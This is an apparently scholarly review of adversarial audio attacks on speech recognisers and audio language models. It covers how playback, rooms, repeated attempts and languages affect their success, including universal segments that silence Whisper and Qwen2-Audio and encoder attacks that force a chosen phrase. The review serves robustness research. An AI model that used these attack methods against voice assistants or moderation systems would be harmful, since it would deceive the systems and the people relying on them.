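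He expected a penalty that pushes the perturbation below the threshold of hearing to weaken the attack, but the version with the penalty succeeded four times and the version without it never did. The version with the penalty also took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with one hour for the other, so the extra computation may explain the difference. Its perturbation was still audible as noise.

### Attacks that do not add a faint signal

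The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* survived playback much better. It converts speech into the internal features of another speech model, alters those features, and uses a vocoder (a network that turns features into sound) to regenerate the whole recording. The change is therefore part of the speech and just as loud. In the over-the-air test, the WER was 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for attacked speech, an effect of 70.8 points.

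This almost equals the 70.7 points of the digital test in English, but comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of playback. The playback test used different speakers from those in the digital test's LibriSpeech recordings, and the paper does not name the recogniser that transcribed the played recordings.

This attack only has to cause errors, so distortion from the room tends to help it, whereas any distortion hinders an attack meant to produce an exact sentence. The 7.45% figure for clean playback shows that the room and equipment alone caused few errors, but not whether playback and attack together cause more errors than the sum of their separate effects. Testing that would have required feeding the same 100 attacked files directly to the recogniser.

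A second approach, used in *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), starts with the text of a command. The attack feeds this text to a speech synthesiser, alters the synthesiser's internal representation of it before any sound is produced, and then weakens parts of the resulting spectrum. The goal is audio that is as unlike the original command as possible but that the recogniser still transcribes correctly. The search needs only the transcripts, so it works with black-box access. For playback, it keeps a candidate only if the recogniser gets the command right both with and without added noise. It does not simulate reverberation, because the researchers had found that reverberation did little harm in a home.

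ALIF thus avoids the main weakness of a perturbation, because the part of the signal that has to survive is a whole spoken command. However, people can sometimes understand that command. Twenty volunteers rated the intelligibility of the digital versions at 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their transcripts had a WER of 80%, but the WER was 55% for the five native English speakers among them. Several of the paper's reviewers found the samples easy to understand. Some of ALIF's success over the air may therefore come from audio that still sounds like the command.

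### ALIF by room, loudspeaker, distance and noise

Cheng and colleagues first played their audio in a bedroom, 15 centimetres from a microphone, and sent the recordings to four cloud transcription services. They tested twelve phrases on each service, for 48 combinations. Averaged over 14 settings of the attack, 69% of the combinations worked when the audio files were sent directly and 54% worked after playback. With the best setting, the number that worked fell from 41 to 39. The count favoured playback, because a phrase passed if at least one of three recordings gave the right text.

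The tests on voice assistants changed the system as well as the channel. The researchers played audio made for Amazon's cloud service to an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, and audio made for Microsoft's service to the Cortana assistant on a laptop. A failure could therefore come from the room or from differences between the assistant and the cloud service, and the paper reports no test that separates these causes.

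The most detailed trials used two rooms, three loudspeakers and five distances. Each cell of the table gives how many of the seven commands succeeded, first for the Echo and then for Cortana.

| Distance | Bedroom: Edifier | Bedroom: Marshall | Bedroom: JBL | Meeting room: Edifier | Meeting room: Marshall | Meeting room: JBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 3, 3 |
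| 30 cm | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 2, 6 | 6, 5 | 6, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 50 cm | 3, 7 | 3, 6 | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 3, 6 | 1, 3 |
| 1 m | 3, 7 | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 m | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any single cell is weak evidence, since six successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate between about 49% and 97%. Totals over a row or block of cells are more reliable, but less so than the number of trials suggests, because they reuse the same few commands.

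The assistants accepted fewer commands overall as distance increased. In the bedroom, the total over all loudspeakers and both assistants fell from 34 of 42 at 15 centimetres to 18 of 42 at 2 metres. In the meeting room, it fell from 27 to 7. But with the Edifier loudspeaker in the bedroom, Cortana accepted five of the seven commands at 15 centimetres and all seven at 1 metre. When Schönherr and colleagues tested distances from 1 to 6 metres, the WER of one version of their attack also improved at the larger distances. Reflections reinforce or cancel each other differently at every position, so the result of a test at one spot per distance also depends on which spot was chosen.

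The two rooms gave similar results up to 50 centimetres, with 84 of 126 commands accepted in the bedroom and 77 of 126 in the meeting room. At 1 and 2 metres, 43 of 84 were accepted in the bedroom and 18 of 84 in the meeting room. Cheng and colleagues measured the sound level in every trial, and the averages for the two rooms at those distances were within 1 dB of each other, so loudness does not explain the difference. They suspect the meeting room's stronger reverberation. This fits the pattern, because the direct sound is much louder than the reflections close to a loudspeaker, while reflections make up more of what the microphone receives farther away.

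Cheng and colleagues conclude that the three loudspeakers performed similarly, apart from the JBL in the meeting room. In the bedroom, the totals were 43 of 70 for the Edifier, 44 for the Marshall and 40 for the JBL. In the meeting room, they were 41, 36 and only 18. Researchers would have seen little sign that the loudspeaker matters if they had tested only in the bedroom, or that the room matters if they had tested only the Edifier.

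The paper also says that the attack still succeeds more than half the time at 2 metres. That holds for two of the twelve results at that distance, both from the bedroom, with four of seven commands succeeding in each. The reviewers questioned how well the attack would work in practice because its success rate fell so much beyond 15 centimetres.

A separate trial added white noise to the room. The SNR in this trial compares the played attack with that noise, so it differs from the SNR of a perturbation.

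| Attack relative to room noise | Echo | Cortana |
|---|---|---|
| about 37 dB | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| about 25 dB | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| about 13 dB | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| about 3 dB | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

The attack still worked in fairly quiet conditions, but its success rate fell by about half somewhere between 25 and 13 dB. The reviewers compared the 20 dB the attack needs to the difference between a bedroom and a restaurant.

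Two features of these trials make the percentages hard to carry elsewhere. The seven commands for each assistant appear to be the ones that had already worked as files, out of ten commands for the Echo and twelve phrases for Cortana. A result of 6 of 7 on the Echo is therefore 6 of 10 if the commands that failed earlier count too. The paper also reports no trials with ordinary spoken commands at the same distances and noise levels. An assistant that mishears a normal voice at 2 metres would also mishear the attack, and the counts cannot tell that apart from a failure of the attack itself. (The researchers retested the digital versions of their audio after three months, but not the versions for playback.)

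### Repeated attempts

In the main test on voice assistants, Cheng and colleagues played each file ten times and counted a success if the assistant transcribed the command correctly at least once. They do not repeat this rule for the trials by room and distance, but it was probably the same, because the trial with the Marshall loudspeaker at 15 centimetres in the bedroom has the same counts as the main test, six for the Echo and seven for Cortana.

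The rule makes a large difference. If each play succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n plays is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 10% and ten plays, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The table shows other values for three, five and ten plays, the numbers these studies used.

| Chance per play | At least one success in 3 plays | In 5 plays | In 10 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
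| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

The bedroom totals were 34 of 42 (81%) at 15 centimetres and 18 of 42 (43%) at 2 metres. If a command counted as a success when at least one of ten plays worked, and every command had the same chance on every play, a chance per play of only about 15% at the shorter distance and 5% at the longer one would produce these totals. The true average success rate per play could be much higher, because some commands may have worked every time and others never, in which case repeating the plays added nothing. The paper does not give the number of successes for each command, which is needed to settle this.

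The rule also distorts the generalisation gap, sometimes shrinking it and sometimes widening it. Suppose an attack succeeds in 50% of plays in one room and 20% in another. The gap per play is 30 percentage points, but with ten attempts it shrinks to about 11, because both rates are then close to 100%. If the rates per play are 10% and 1%, the gap grows from 9 points to just over 55. Two studies could therefore report very different gaps for the same attack in the same rooms.

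Both ways of counting are valid. An attacker who can leave a loudspeaker running in an empty house may need only one success in ten plays, but one with a single chance during a phone call needs a high success rate per play. The published figures cannot be compared until someone converts them to the same measure. Protopopov's 40% is a share of plays, and because he tested one file, the rule used for the voice assistants would have given 100%. Yakura and Sakuma also reported shares of plays. Schönherr and colleagues played each recording five times and counted those that gave the exact sentence at least once, so their success rate per play was probably even lower than the 4 in 60 in their table.

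### Radio, internet calls and voice authentication

Yakura and Sakuma also broadcast their files by FM radio and recorded the output of a portable receiver. The six files that had worked in every play from the loudspeaker also worked in every play by radio. They selected six quieter files that worked at least half the time by both methods. These succeeded in 60% to 90% of plays from the loudspeaker and 50% to 100% by radio. They had not simulated a radio link when computing the files, but they suggest that the random noise added during the computation also prepared the files for broadcast noise.

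Calls over the internet compress the audio, may narrow its frequency range and sometimes lose short pieces of it. Liu and colleagues published an attack for this channel, TAINT, in 2022. Cheng and colleagues report that TAINT accounts for the call channel when computing the attack and needs about 1,500 queries to the recogniser for each file. An attack that works over a call can still fail after a routine change of format. When Liu and colleagues reduced the audio to 16,000 samples per second and then converted it back to 48,000, none of their attacks succeeded. This conversion removes frequencies above 8,000 Hz, which are mostly unnecessary for speech.

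Cheng and colleagues ran similar tests on 44 digital ALIF files that had all worked before. When they reduced the files to 12,000 samples per second, 17 still worked. At 8,000, the traditional rate for telephone speech, 9 did. Filtering out everything above 4,000 Hz left 12 of the 44 working, and filtering out everything below 500 Hz left 6. These tests involved no room or noise, so they show how much harm a narrower frequency range can do by itself. But they used the versions of the attack meant for direct input, and the versions built for playback might have done better.

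There is less published evidence on over-the-air attacks against speaker verifiers, although *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* provides a dataset for studying them. The room and microphone also change the similarity scores of genuine speakers. If an operator lowers the verifier's threshold to recognise customers from across a room, weaker attacks will also pass. An attack's over-the-air success rate therefore means little without the verifier's acceptance rates for genuine speakers and ordinary impostors in the same room.

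Kamel and colleagues judge that synthetic voices survive playback better than perturbations do. A plausible reason is that a synthetic voice carries the false identity in the whole sound at full loudness, whereas a perturbation is a faint addition that noise can cover. The results for ALIF and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* suggest the same for speech recognisers, since both methods generate the entire recording. However, neither study played a conventional perturbation through the same loudspeaker for comparison.

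## One attack signal tested on new datasets and languages

Testing an attack signal on a new dataset or language changes only the speech that accompanies it, whereas playing it through a loudspeaker in a room alters the signal itself. In tests so far, universal signals have lost little effectiveness between English datasets but much more between some languages.

### Why one signal can work on many recordings

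Whisper's vocabulary includes special tokens that never appear as text. One of them marks the end of the transcript, and Whisper stops when it produces that token. Raina and colleagues searched for a short sound that would make the end token come first. With a for the attack segment and x for a recording, the search was

choose a to maximise the average, over recordings x, of log P(end token comes first | a followed by x)

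As with simulated rooms, averaging over many recordings favours changes that work whatever the person says. There is also little risk of overfitting to the training speech, because the segment has only 10,240 numbers, fitted to 2,864 recordings. Longer training only made the attack stronger.

The researchers measured how strongly small changes to the attack segment and to the speech would affect Whisper's first token. When the attack on the medium-sized model worked, this sensitivity averaged 3,371 for the segment and 143 for the speech. When it failed, the averages were 314 and 803. These results are consistent with the segment acting as a spoken version of the end token, but they do not explain why some recordings resist it. No real word sounds like the end token, and each model seems to represent it differently, which may be why the segments failed on other Whisper models.

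A universal signal can also target the encoder, the part of a speech language model that turns sound into numerical input for the language model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) synthesised a spoken phrase and stored the encoder's output for it. They then computed one perturbation that pushes the encoder's output for any speech towards the stored output. If the two outputs are close enough, the language model receives almost the same input as if someone had spoken the phrase.

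Ziv and colleagues learned their perturbations on LibriSpeech and tested them on Qwen2-Audio with three English test sets: a harder part of LibriSpeech, telephone-style speech with American, British and Australian accents, and one-second spoken commands. Averaged over the three sets, the model output exactly the chosen phrase for 72.8% to 92.6% of recordings, depending on the phrase. These averages can hide a weak result on one set. An attack that always succeeded on two sets but worked on only 18% of recordings in the third would still average about 73%.

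If a signal controls the model's internal representation this directly, the speaker, the recording style and even the language should matter little.

### Talks, broadcasts and volunteers' recordings

The 2024 results of Raina and colleagues support this for English speech. Their segments for eight Whisper models caused empty transcripts for 97.8% to 99.7% of LibriSpeech test recordings. On TED-LIUM (TED talks), MGB (BBC television) and Artie (volunteers' recordings from Common Voice), the success rate ranged from 92.4% to 100%. No segment's rate on these datasets was more than 6.2 percentage points below its LibriSpeech rate, and a few were slightly above it.

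The attack failed mostly on long LibriSpeech recordings. With the medium model, the normal transcript averaged 43 words for recordings where the attack failed and 17 where it worked. Even where it failed, the attack cut the transcript to an average of 25 words. Longer recordings alone might therefore lower a dataset's success rate. Length cannot explain every drop, however, because the lowest rate came from Artie, whose sentences average fewer than nine words.

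Ma and colleagues extended the method to Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper large-v3's encoder to a language model with about seven billion parameters. A 0.64-second segment, long enough to work on Whisper, silenced none of the LibriSpeech test recordings. A 1.6-second segment silenced 95.8% of them, and a 3.2-second segment silenced 99.9%.

All the transfer tests used the 3.2-second segment, which was learned on LibriSpeech with the model instructed to transcribe. The tests covered that instruction and two others. The table gives the percentage of recordings for which the model returned nothing.

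| Test set | Transcribe | Translate into French | Identify the speaker's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 99.9 | 99.7 | 97.0 |
| TED-LIUM | 96.7 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| MGB | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Artie | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| FLEURS, English | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FLEURS, French | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| FLEURS, German | 74.0 | 58.7 | 83.3 |
| FLEURS, Japanese | 93.7 | 88.9 | 92.6 |
| FLEURS, Chinese | 98.4 | 99.8 | 77.9 |

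With the transcription instruction, the attack lost at most 3.2 points on the new English datasets. Qwen2-Audio never returned an empty transcript for unaltered LibriSpeech speech, so the attack caused almost all the empty transcripts on that dataset.

Ma and colleagues report a success rate of over 97% with the other two instructions on the English test sets, but the gender question on TED-LIUM is an exception at 85.2%. Changing only the dataset, from LibriSpeech to TED-LIUM, lowered the rate by 3.2 points, and changing only the instruction lowered it by 2.9. Changing both lowered it by 14.7 points, more than twice the sum of the separate losses, which testing one change at a time would not have revealed.

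A difference in loudness also limits the comparison with Whisper, because Raina and colleagues capped the amplitude of their segments and the segment that produced these transfer results had no cap. A segment with the same cap still silenced 98.3% of LibriSpeech recordings, but Ma and colleagues report no results for it on other datasets or unfamiliar languages.

They also learned a segment that made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when told to translate it into French. The output had a WER of 6.3% against the English transcript, close to the 5.2% of ordinary transcription. When the model was told to translate into Chinese, a language not used in the search, the WER was 6.4%. When asked for the speaker's gender in French, the model was still right 91.5% of the time but answered almost entirely in English, so this segment seems to have changed the output language more than the task.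 A version learned from human transcripts instead of the model's own often made the model transcribe the speech and ignore the gender question.

### From English to other languages

Raina and colleagues tested their English-trained segments on speech in other languages by having Whisper translate it into English. The recordings came from FLEURS, a collection of the same sentences spoken in 102 languages. The table gives the percentage of recordings silenced for each of the four multilingual models they attacked.

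| Whisper model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Base | 73.1 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Small | 53.4 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| Medium | 10.5 | 50.7 | 21.7 | 15.5 |

These losses are far larger than those between English datasets. The paper reports that success tended to fall as languages became more distant from English, but the pattern is weak, since the segment for the small model worked best on Korean and the one for the medium model worked worst on French. The test changed both the task and the language, so separating their effects would require results for transcribing the same French, German, Russian and Korean recordings.

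Ma and colleagues filled this gap for Qwen2-Audio by keeping the transcription instruction. They also tested English recordings from FLEURS, which separates the effect of the dataset from that of the language. The attack did no worse on English FLEURS than on LibriSpeech. Compared with English FLEURS, it lost 1.6 points on Chinese, 6.3 on Japanese, 8.0 on French and 26.0 on German.

(The two identical French figures in the earlier table are less surprising than they look, because translating French speech into French amounts to transcribing it.)

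Chance alone is unlikely to explain the German result. The test set has 858 German recordings, which gives a margin of error of about three points if they are independent. When the attack failed, it also tended to fail almost completely. The German output averaged 4.3 words over all recordings. Silenced recordings contribute no words, so the remaining 26% must average about 17 words each. For comparison, unaltered FLEURS recordings averaged 22 words in English and 25 in French.

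The size of the German effect is slightly uncertain for another reason. Ma and colleagues report that the model never produced an empty transcript for unaltered English, French or Chinese recordings, but they give no such figure for German or Japanese. If the model returned nothing for some unaltered German recordings, the attack itself contributed less than 74 points.

### Possible reasons for the German result

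Ma and colleagues note that German is an exception but do not explain why. Distance from English cannot be the whole reason, since the attack worked far better on Japanese and Chinese, which are much further from English than German is.

Recording length is a more plausible cause, because the Whisper segments also worked less well on long recordings. Calculated from the published totals, the average recording is about 13 seconds long in German and 10 in English and French. But the Japanese recordings also average about 13 seconds, and the attack silenced 93.7% of them. Length could still matter combined with something else.

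German does not seem to be generally resistant to such attacks. In the translation tests on Whisper, it had the highest success rate of the four languages for the medium model and the second highest for the base and small models. In the tests on Qwen2-Audio, Chinese was the weakest language when the instruction asked for the speaker's gender. The most resistant language therefore varies with the model, the segment and the instruction.

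The weakness may be specific to this segment. This kind of search can produce different segments depending on where it starts, and Raina and colleagues needed two or three random starts to find strong enough segments for the two base models. Ma and colleagues report their language results for a single segment, so another might have been weakest on French or Japanese. Loudness could also explain the weakness, because the segment's amplitude is fixed and it is therefore quieter relative to louder speech. The paper gives no speech levels for the five languages.

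Running the search from several starting points would show whether German is always the weakest language. Comparing recordings of matched length and loudness would test the other two explanations. Until someone runs these tests, the 74% is a result for one segment on one set of German recordings.

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, a single perturbation trained on ten sentences from each of seven languages made Whisper's medium model misidentify speech as Serbian. It raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in all seven languages at an SNR of about 40 dB. The test used new sentences in the same seven languages, so it doesn't show how well the perturbation would work in other languages.

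There is some evidence from speech translation systems. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations computed for more output languages carried over better to output languages left out of the search. This result concerns the languages the system writes, but a new spoken language changes the sound that reaches the encoder. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, avoided this problem by learning a separate segment for each spoken language.

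### Attacks that silence one language and spare another

An attack can also be designed to affect languages differently. Ma and colleagues learned segments on FLEURS recordings in two languages at once, aiming to make Qwen2-Audio return nothing for one language and a normal transcript for the other. The table gives their results on new recordings in the same languages. Error rates are per word for English and French and per character for Chinese.

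| Language to silence | Language to spare | Silenced as intended | Silenced by mistake | Error on spared language, before and after | Silenced as intended, with loudness cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 85.4% | 0.0% | 10.3%, 12.6% | 21.6% |
| French | English | 62.1% | 2.6% | 5.6%, 19.0% | 32.5% |
| English | Chinese | 85.4% | 0.0% | 9.9%, 10.3% | 18.1% |
| Chinese | English | 92.6% | 0.0% | 5.6%, 14.9% | 63.7% |

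The segment targeting Chinese produced a gap of 92.6 percentage points. It silenced no English recordings, so someone who tested it only on English might conclude that it was harmless, although English errors rose from 5.6% to 14.9%. Errors rose much less when French or Chinese was the spared language.

Ma and colleagues suggest that English and Chinese are easier to separate than English and French because they differ more. The results only partly support this. Chinese was easier to silence than French, but the attacks silenced exactly the same share of English recordings whether they were designed to spare French or Chinese.

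A loudness cap considerably weakened all four attacks, although the same cap had weakened the ordinary silencing attack by only 1.6 points on LibriSpeech. With the cap, the segments silenced only about a fifth of English recordings. A plausible reason is that stopping the model for one language while leaving it running for another is harder than simply stopping it.

The same method could also silence recordings selectively by the speaker's gender. One segment silenced 92.2% of women's recordings and 14.7% of men's. Another silenced 71.2% of men's recordings and left most of the women's intact.

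These attacks show that the effect of a fixed sound can depend on the language spoken after it. A search on English speech alone does not penalise this dependence, so it could unintentionally produce a segment that works less well on German.

### A generator trained on another dataset

Xie and colleagues tested a different kind of reuse. Their attack computes a new perturbation for every recording, but the same trained network generates them all. They trained one generator on LibriSpeech and another on English recordings from Common Voice, then tested each on both datasets. The target was always the same Wav2Vec 2.0 recogniser.

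The LibriSpeech training set has about 1,000 speakers and clips averaging 12.7 seconds, while Common Voice has nearly 100,000 speakers with accents from around the world, recorded on their own microphones, and clips averaging 5.3 seconds. Because the recogniser's clean WER was about 2% on LibriSpeech but 26% on Common Voice, Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised a recording's WER by a set amount above its clean value.

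Results also depend on the length of the prefix, the speech that the system receives before it acts. A longer prefix gives the generator more input, but it also gives the recogniser more clean speech and restricts the test to longer recordings. Each cell of the table lists the result for the generator trained on LibriSpeech, then the result for the one trained on Common Voice. The figures are percentages of recordings whose WER rose by at least 10 or 100 points.

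| Prefix | LibriSpeech, 10 points | LibriSpeech, 100 points | Common Voice, 10 points | Common Voice, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 76.5, 61.2 | 14.6, 9.4 | 98.3, 98.0 | 85.5, 80.9 |
| 2 seconds | 77.0, 66.5 | 8.4, 9.5 | 97.8, 98.1 | 82.5, 84.5 |
| 3 seconds | 64.3, 63.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 96.2, 97.4 | 74.3, 79.7 |
| 4 seconds | 60.6, 52.3 | 1.5, 0.1 | 94.0, 95.0 | 76.3, 48.5 |

Xie and colleagues report that the two generators' success rates on LibriSpeech were within one percentage point of each other, but only for prefixes of two and three seconds and for WER increases of at least 50 or 100 points. At two seconds and 100 points, the published figures differ by 1.1 percentage points. At the 10-point threshold, the success rate of the generator trained on Common Voice was lower by 15.3 percentage points with a one-second prefix, 10.5 with two seconds and 8.3 with four. With a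 three-second prefix, fewer than 3% of LibriSpeech recordings reached the 100-point threshold with either generator, so the two rates could not differ by much.

The attack carried over to LibriSpeech, where the generator trained on the other dataset still damaged more than half of the recordings at every prefix. However, the figures do not support the stronger claim that the choice of training data made no difference.

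On Common Voice, both generators passed the 10-point threshold for at least 94% of recordings, which leaves little room for a gap between them. The recogniser already made many errors on this dataset, and the clips are short. A three-second perturbation covers more than half of an average Common Voice clip but only about a quarter of an average LibriSpeech training clip. Extra words also raise the WER faster when the reference text is short.

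The generator trained on LibriSpeech beat the one trained on Common Voice by 27.8 points on Common Voice itself, at the 100-point threshold and with a four-second prefix. Xie and colleagues suspect that too few Common Voice training clips were long enough for that prefix. They trained both generators for the same number of steps, which was about four passes through LibriSpeech but less than half a pass through Common Voice. Differences between the generators may therefore reflect the number of passes as well as the content of the data.

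### New recordings and real playback

All of these tests used digital audio. The datasets contain speech from many rooms and microphones, but the researchers added the attack afterwards. For a perturbation δ mixed into speech x, with h for the combined effect of room and equipment,

dataset test = (h ∗ x) + δ

playback test = h ∗ (x + δ) + noise

In a dataset test, the room and microphone affect only the speech, and the attack reaches the model unchanged. This holds even for the telephone-style recordings that Ziv and colleagues used. A high success rate on Common Voice or TED-LIUM is therefore good evidence that an attack works on varied speech, but not that it would work when played through a loudspeaker. The same applies to attack segments placed before the speech, since a room would also distort them and smear them into the first words.

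Raina and colleagues recommend that future tests vary the distance of the speech, the background noise and the recording conditions one at a time. They also warn that background noise could contaminate a very quiet segment. In their tests and those of Ma and colleagues, the segment always came at the start of the recording. A recogniser that listens continuously might cut the audio at another point, so the segment would arrive in the middle of its input or in two pieces.

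The results apply more directly to files uploaded to an automatic moderation service, because the audio isn't played through a loudspeaker and the uploader chooses where to put the segment. For the attack to work, the service would still have to run the targeted model and leave the audio largely unchanged, but many services compress uploads. Even under ideal conditions, Qwen2-Audio would still have transcribed about a quarter of the German recordings with the segment Ma and colleagues tested.

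## Attacks built separately for each language

The silencing segment that Ma and colleagues learned on English speech worked on every English FLEURS recording but on only 74% of the German ones. German might be just as easy to attack with a segment learned on German speech, but nobody had searched for one. To find out, researchers have to rebuild the attack for each language, usually on a separate recogniser.

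Rebuilding an attack to cover another output language can make it much more successful in that language. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, perturbations computed to force a chosen translation into English succeeded in 59 of 60 trials with English output, but in only 20 of 60 with Mandarin output. When the search covered both languages, the attack succeeded in 60 of 60 trials for Mandarin and 58 of 60 for English, which shows that Mandarin output had seemed resistant only because the first search didn't include it.

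### What changes along with the language

A recogniser for another language usually differs in several ways, any of which could make an attack easier or harder. The sounds differ, and in tonal languages such as Mandarin the pitch of a syllable helps determine the word. The link between sound and spelling differs too, so a German listener can usually spell an unknown word from its sound, while an English listener often can't.

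A recogniser's output units vary with the writing system. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) attacked recognisers in four languages. At each step, these recognisers choose from between 32 and 21,128 possible tokens, depending on the language and on whether a token is a character or part of a word. An attack that has to change ten tokens may therefore have to change ten letters in one language and several words in another.

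Developers also have far more transcribed speech for some languages than for others, and recognisers trained on less speech often make more mistakes even without an attack. Recording quality varies too, since one language's test set may come from professional audiobook readers and another's from volunteers with cheap microphones. Shah and colleagues reduced this variation in their benchmark by using audiobooks for both English and Spanish. They found noticeable differences in robustness between speakers of the two languages, but their benchmark covers noise, echo and sound effects as well as attacks.

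### English and German on DeepSpeech

Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) made an early direct comparison between languages in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*. They attacked two models of the same DeepSpeech version, one trained on English and the other on German. In four experiments, each with 40 attack scenarios per language, they tried to make the recogniser output a different sentence of similar length, a longer one, a shorter one, or the original sentence with a negation added.

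The attacks began with Carlini and Wagner's method. A second stage, adapted from Qin and colleagues, then reshaped the perturbation so that the speech would mask it (psychoacoustic hiding). In three of the four experiments, every attack succeeded. In the fourth, which used longer target sentences, the basic attack succeeded in 39 of 40 scenarios in each language. After hiding, it succeeded in 38 for English and 39 for German.

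The two failures of the basic attack probably had more to do with the target's length than its language. In one, the attack had to turn the two words "Poor Alice" into an eight-word command. In the other, which was in German, the target was almost three times as long as the original. The experiment was supposed to use targets only 50% longer.

Because success rates were so close to 100%, the languages could differ only in how much effort and noise an attack needed. Markert and colleagues recorded when the search first succeeded, when it found its best version of the attack, how loud the noise was, and how large a change the attack required. The table shows how many experiments with the basic attack found a statistically significant difference between languages.

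| Measure | German easier | English easier | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Best version found | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Loudness of the noise | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Size of the allowed change | 2 | 1 | 1 |

German was easier to attack in 13 of 16 comparisons. A second test, which uses ranks instead of averages, also found significant differences in those 13 but not in the one where English was easier. The 16 comparisons are not independent, because the four measures describe the same attacks. Finding the best version at an early step also does not necessarily mean the attack was easy, since the search may have stopped improving because it was stuck.

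After hiding, only four of the 16 comparisons were significant, and some favored one language and some the other. The rank-based test found seven significant comparisons, only two of which were among those four. Markert and colleagues conclude that neither language was clearly more robust at this stage.

They also suggest that the noise was harder to hide in German, because the search often gave much more weight to hiding it there. But by their own definition, a high weight indicates a strong attack that keeps working while the search makes it less audible, so the same figures could mean that the noise was easier to hide in German.

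A fifth experiment changed a single sound in a word, for example turning the German *Frau* (woman) into *frei* (free). This seemed to take less work in English, and Markert and colleagues suspect that its irregular spelling is the reason. They had only 21 examples per language and ran no significance test.

The main difficulty is that the two recognisers differed in much more than language. The English one was trained on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, and the German one on about 160 hours of people reading Wikipedia articles and parliamentary records. DeepSpeech also uses a model of likely word sequences, built from 220 million sentences for English and 8 million for German. The reported clean word error rate (WER) is 8.26% for English and 15.1% for German, though the German figure comes from an earlier model that other researchers trained with the same data and settings.

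Markert and colleagues argue that the clean WER alone cannot explain their results, but one recogniser per language is too few to tell. It would have helped to include an English recogniser trained on only 160 of the 1,000 hours. If it had been as easy to attack as the German one, the amount of training data would be the more likely cause.

### Four languages and three kinds of recogniser

While developing a way to detect attacks, Pizarro and colleagues attacked seven recognisers, using 100 short recordings for each. Attacks aimed at a chosen sentence produced exactly that sentence at least 97% of the time in Italian, English, Mandarin and German.

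They also ran three attacks meant only to cause errors. For these, they measured WER against the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording, so every recogniser has a WER of zero before the attack. The table gives the results in percent, next to the ordinary WER on clean recordings.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | PGD | Genetic attack | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 15.7 | 121 | 41.6 | 73.2 |
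| LSTM, English | 5.4 | 95 | 24.5 | 49.8 |
| LSTM with language model, English | 4.2 | 100 | 23.8 | 49.3 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, German | 8.7 | 102 | 30.7 | 49.3 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 with language model, Mandarin | 4.4 | 90 | 36.2 | 62.4 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 4.8 | 126 | 44.1 | 73.8 |
| Transformer with language model, English | 3.1 | 102 | 17.8 | 40.7 |

(The genetic attack is the black-box method that repeatedly recombines the best perturbations.)

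Among the LSTM recognisers, every attack did more damage in Italian than in English. Ordinary noise also raised the Italian WER by 16 points, compared with only 3 for the plain English LSTM, so at least part of the difference is a general weakness with noisy audio. The test speech also came from different datasets, Common Voice for Italian and LibriSpeech for English.

On the Transformer, the attacks caused more errors in Mandarin than in English, even though the clean error rates were only 1.7 points apart. The genetic attack was about 10 dB louder for Mandarin, so that column is not a fair comparison. The Kenansville attack distorted both languages by a similar amount and still caused far more errors in Mandarin. On Wav2Vec 2.0, Kenansville caused more errors in Mandarin than in German, but PGD caused fewer.

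Other studies don't show a consistent weakness in Mandarin, so tone may not be the cause. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the rebuilt attack had a slightly smaller effect on Mandarin than on English. Counting how many wrong characters differ from the right ones only in tone would test the role of tone more directly.

Even which language requires louder noise depends on how researchers measure it. For the chosen-sentence attack on Wav2Vec 2.0, Pizarro and colleagues report an SNR averaged over short segments of 22.2 dB for Mandarin and 20.6 dB for German, so the noise was slightly quieter for Mandarin. A second measure, taken over the whole recording, gives 31.4 dB for Mandarin and 50.9 dB for German, which makes German look far easier to attack.

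### Making Whisper mistake the language

A multilingual recogniser removes one of these problems, because a single model handles every language. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj attacked the medium-sized Whisper using 100 Common Voice sentences in each of seven languages. Whisper normally identifies the language before it transcribes. The attack used a very quiet perturbation (45 dB) to push that identification towards English, Tagalog or Serbian, and did not target the transcription directly.

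*Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) helps explain why one wrong choice of language does so much damage. When the researchers edited the part of Whisper's internal representation that encodes the language, Whisper picked a different language and transcribed in it. On recordings that switch between two languages, Whisper picks one and loses the words spoken in the other. In one dataset it usually translated those words, and WER counts even a good translation as almost entirely wrong.

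For Armenian and Lithuanian, WER under attack exceeded 100%, and the output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the true and false languages. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, which had more training data, the attack could raise WER to 75% or higher. Pushing English recordings towards English had no effect, which suggests that the wrong language caused the damage, not the added noise itself.

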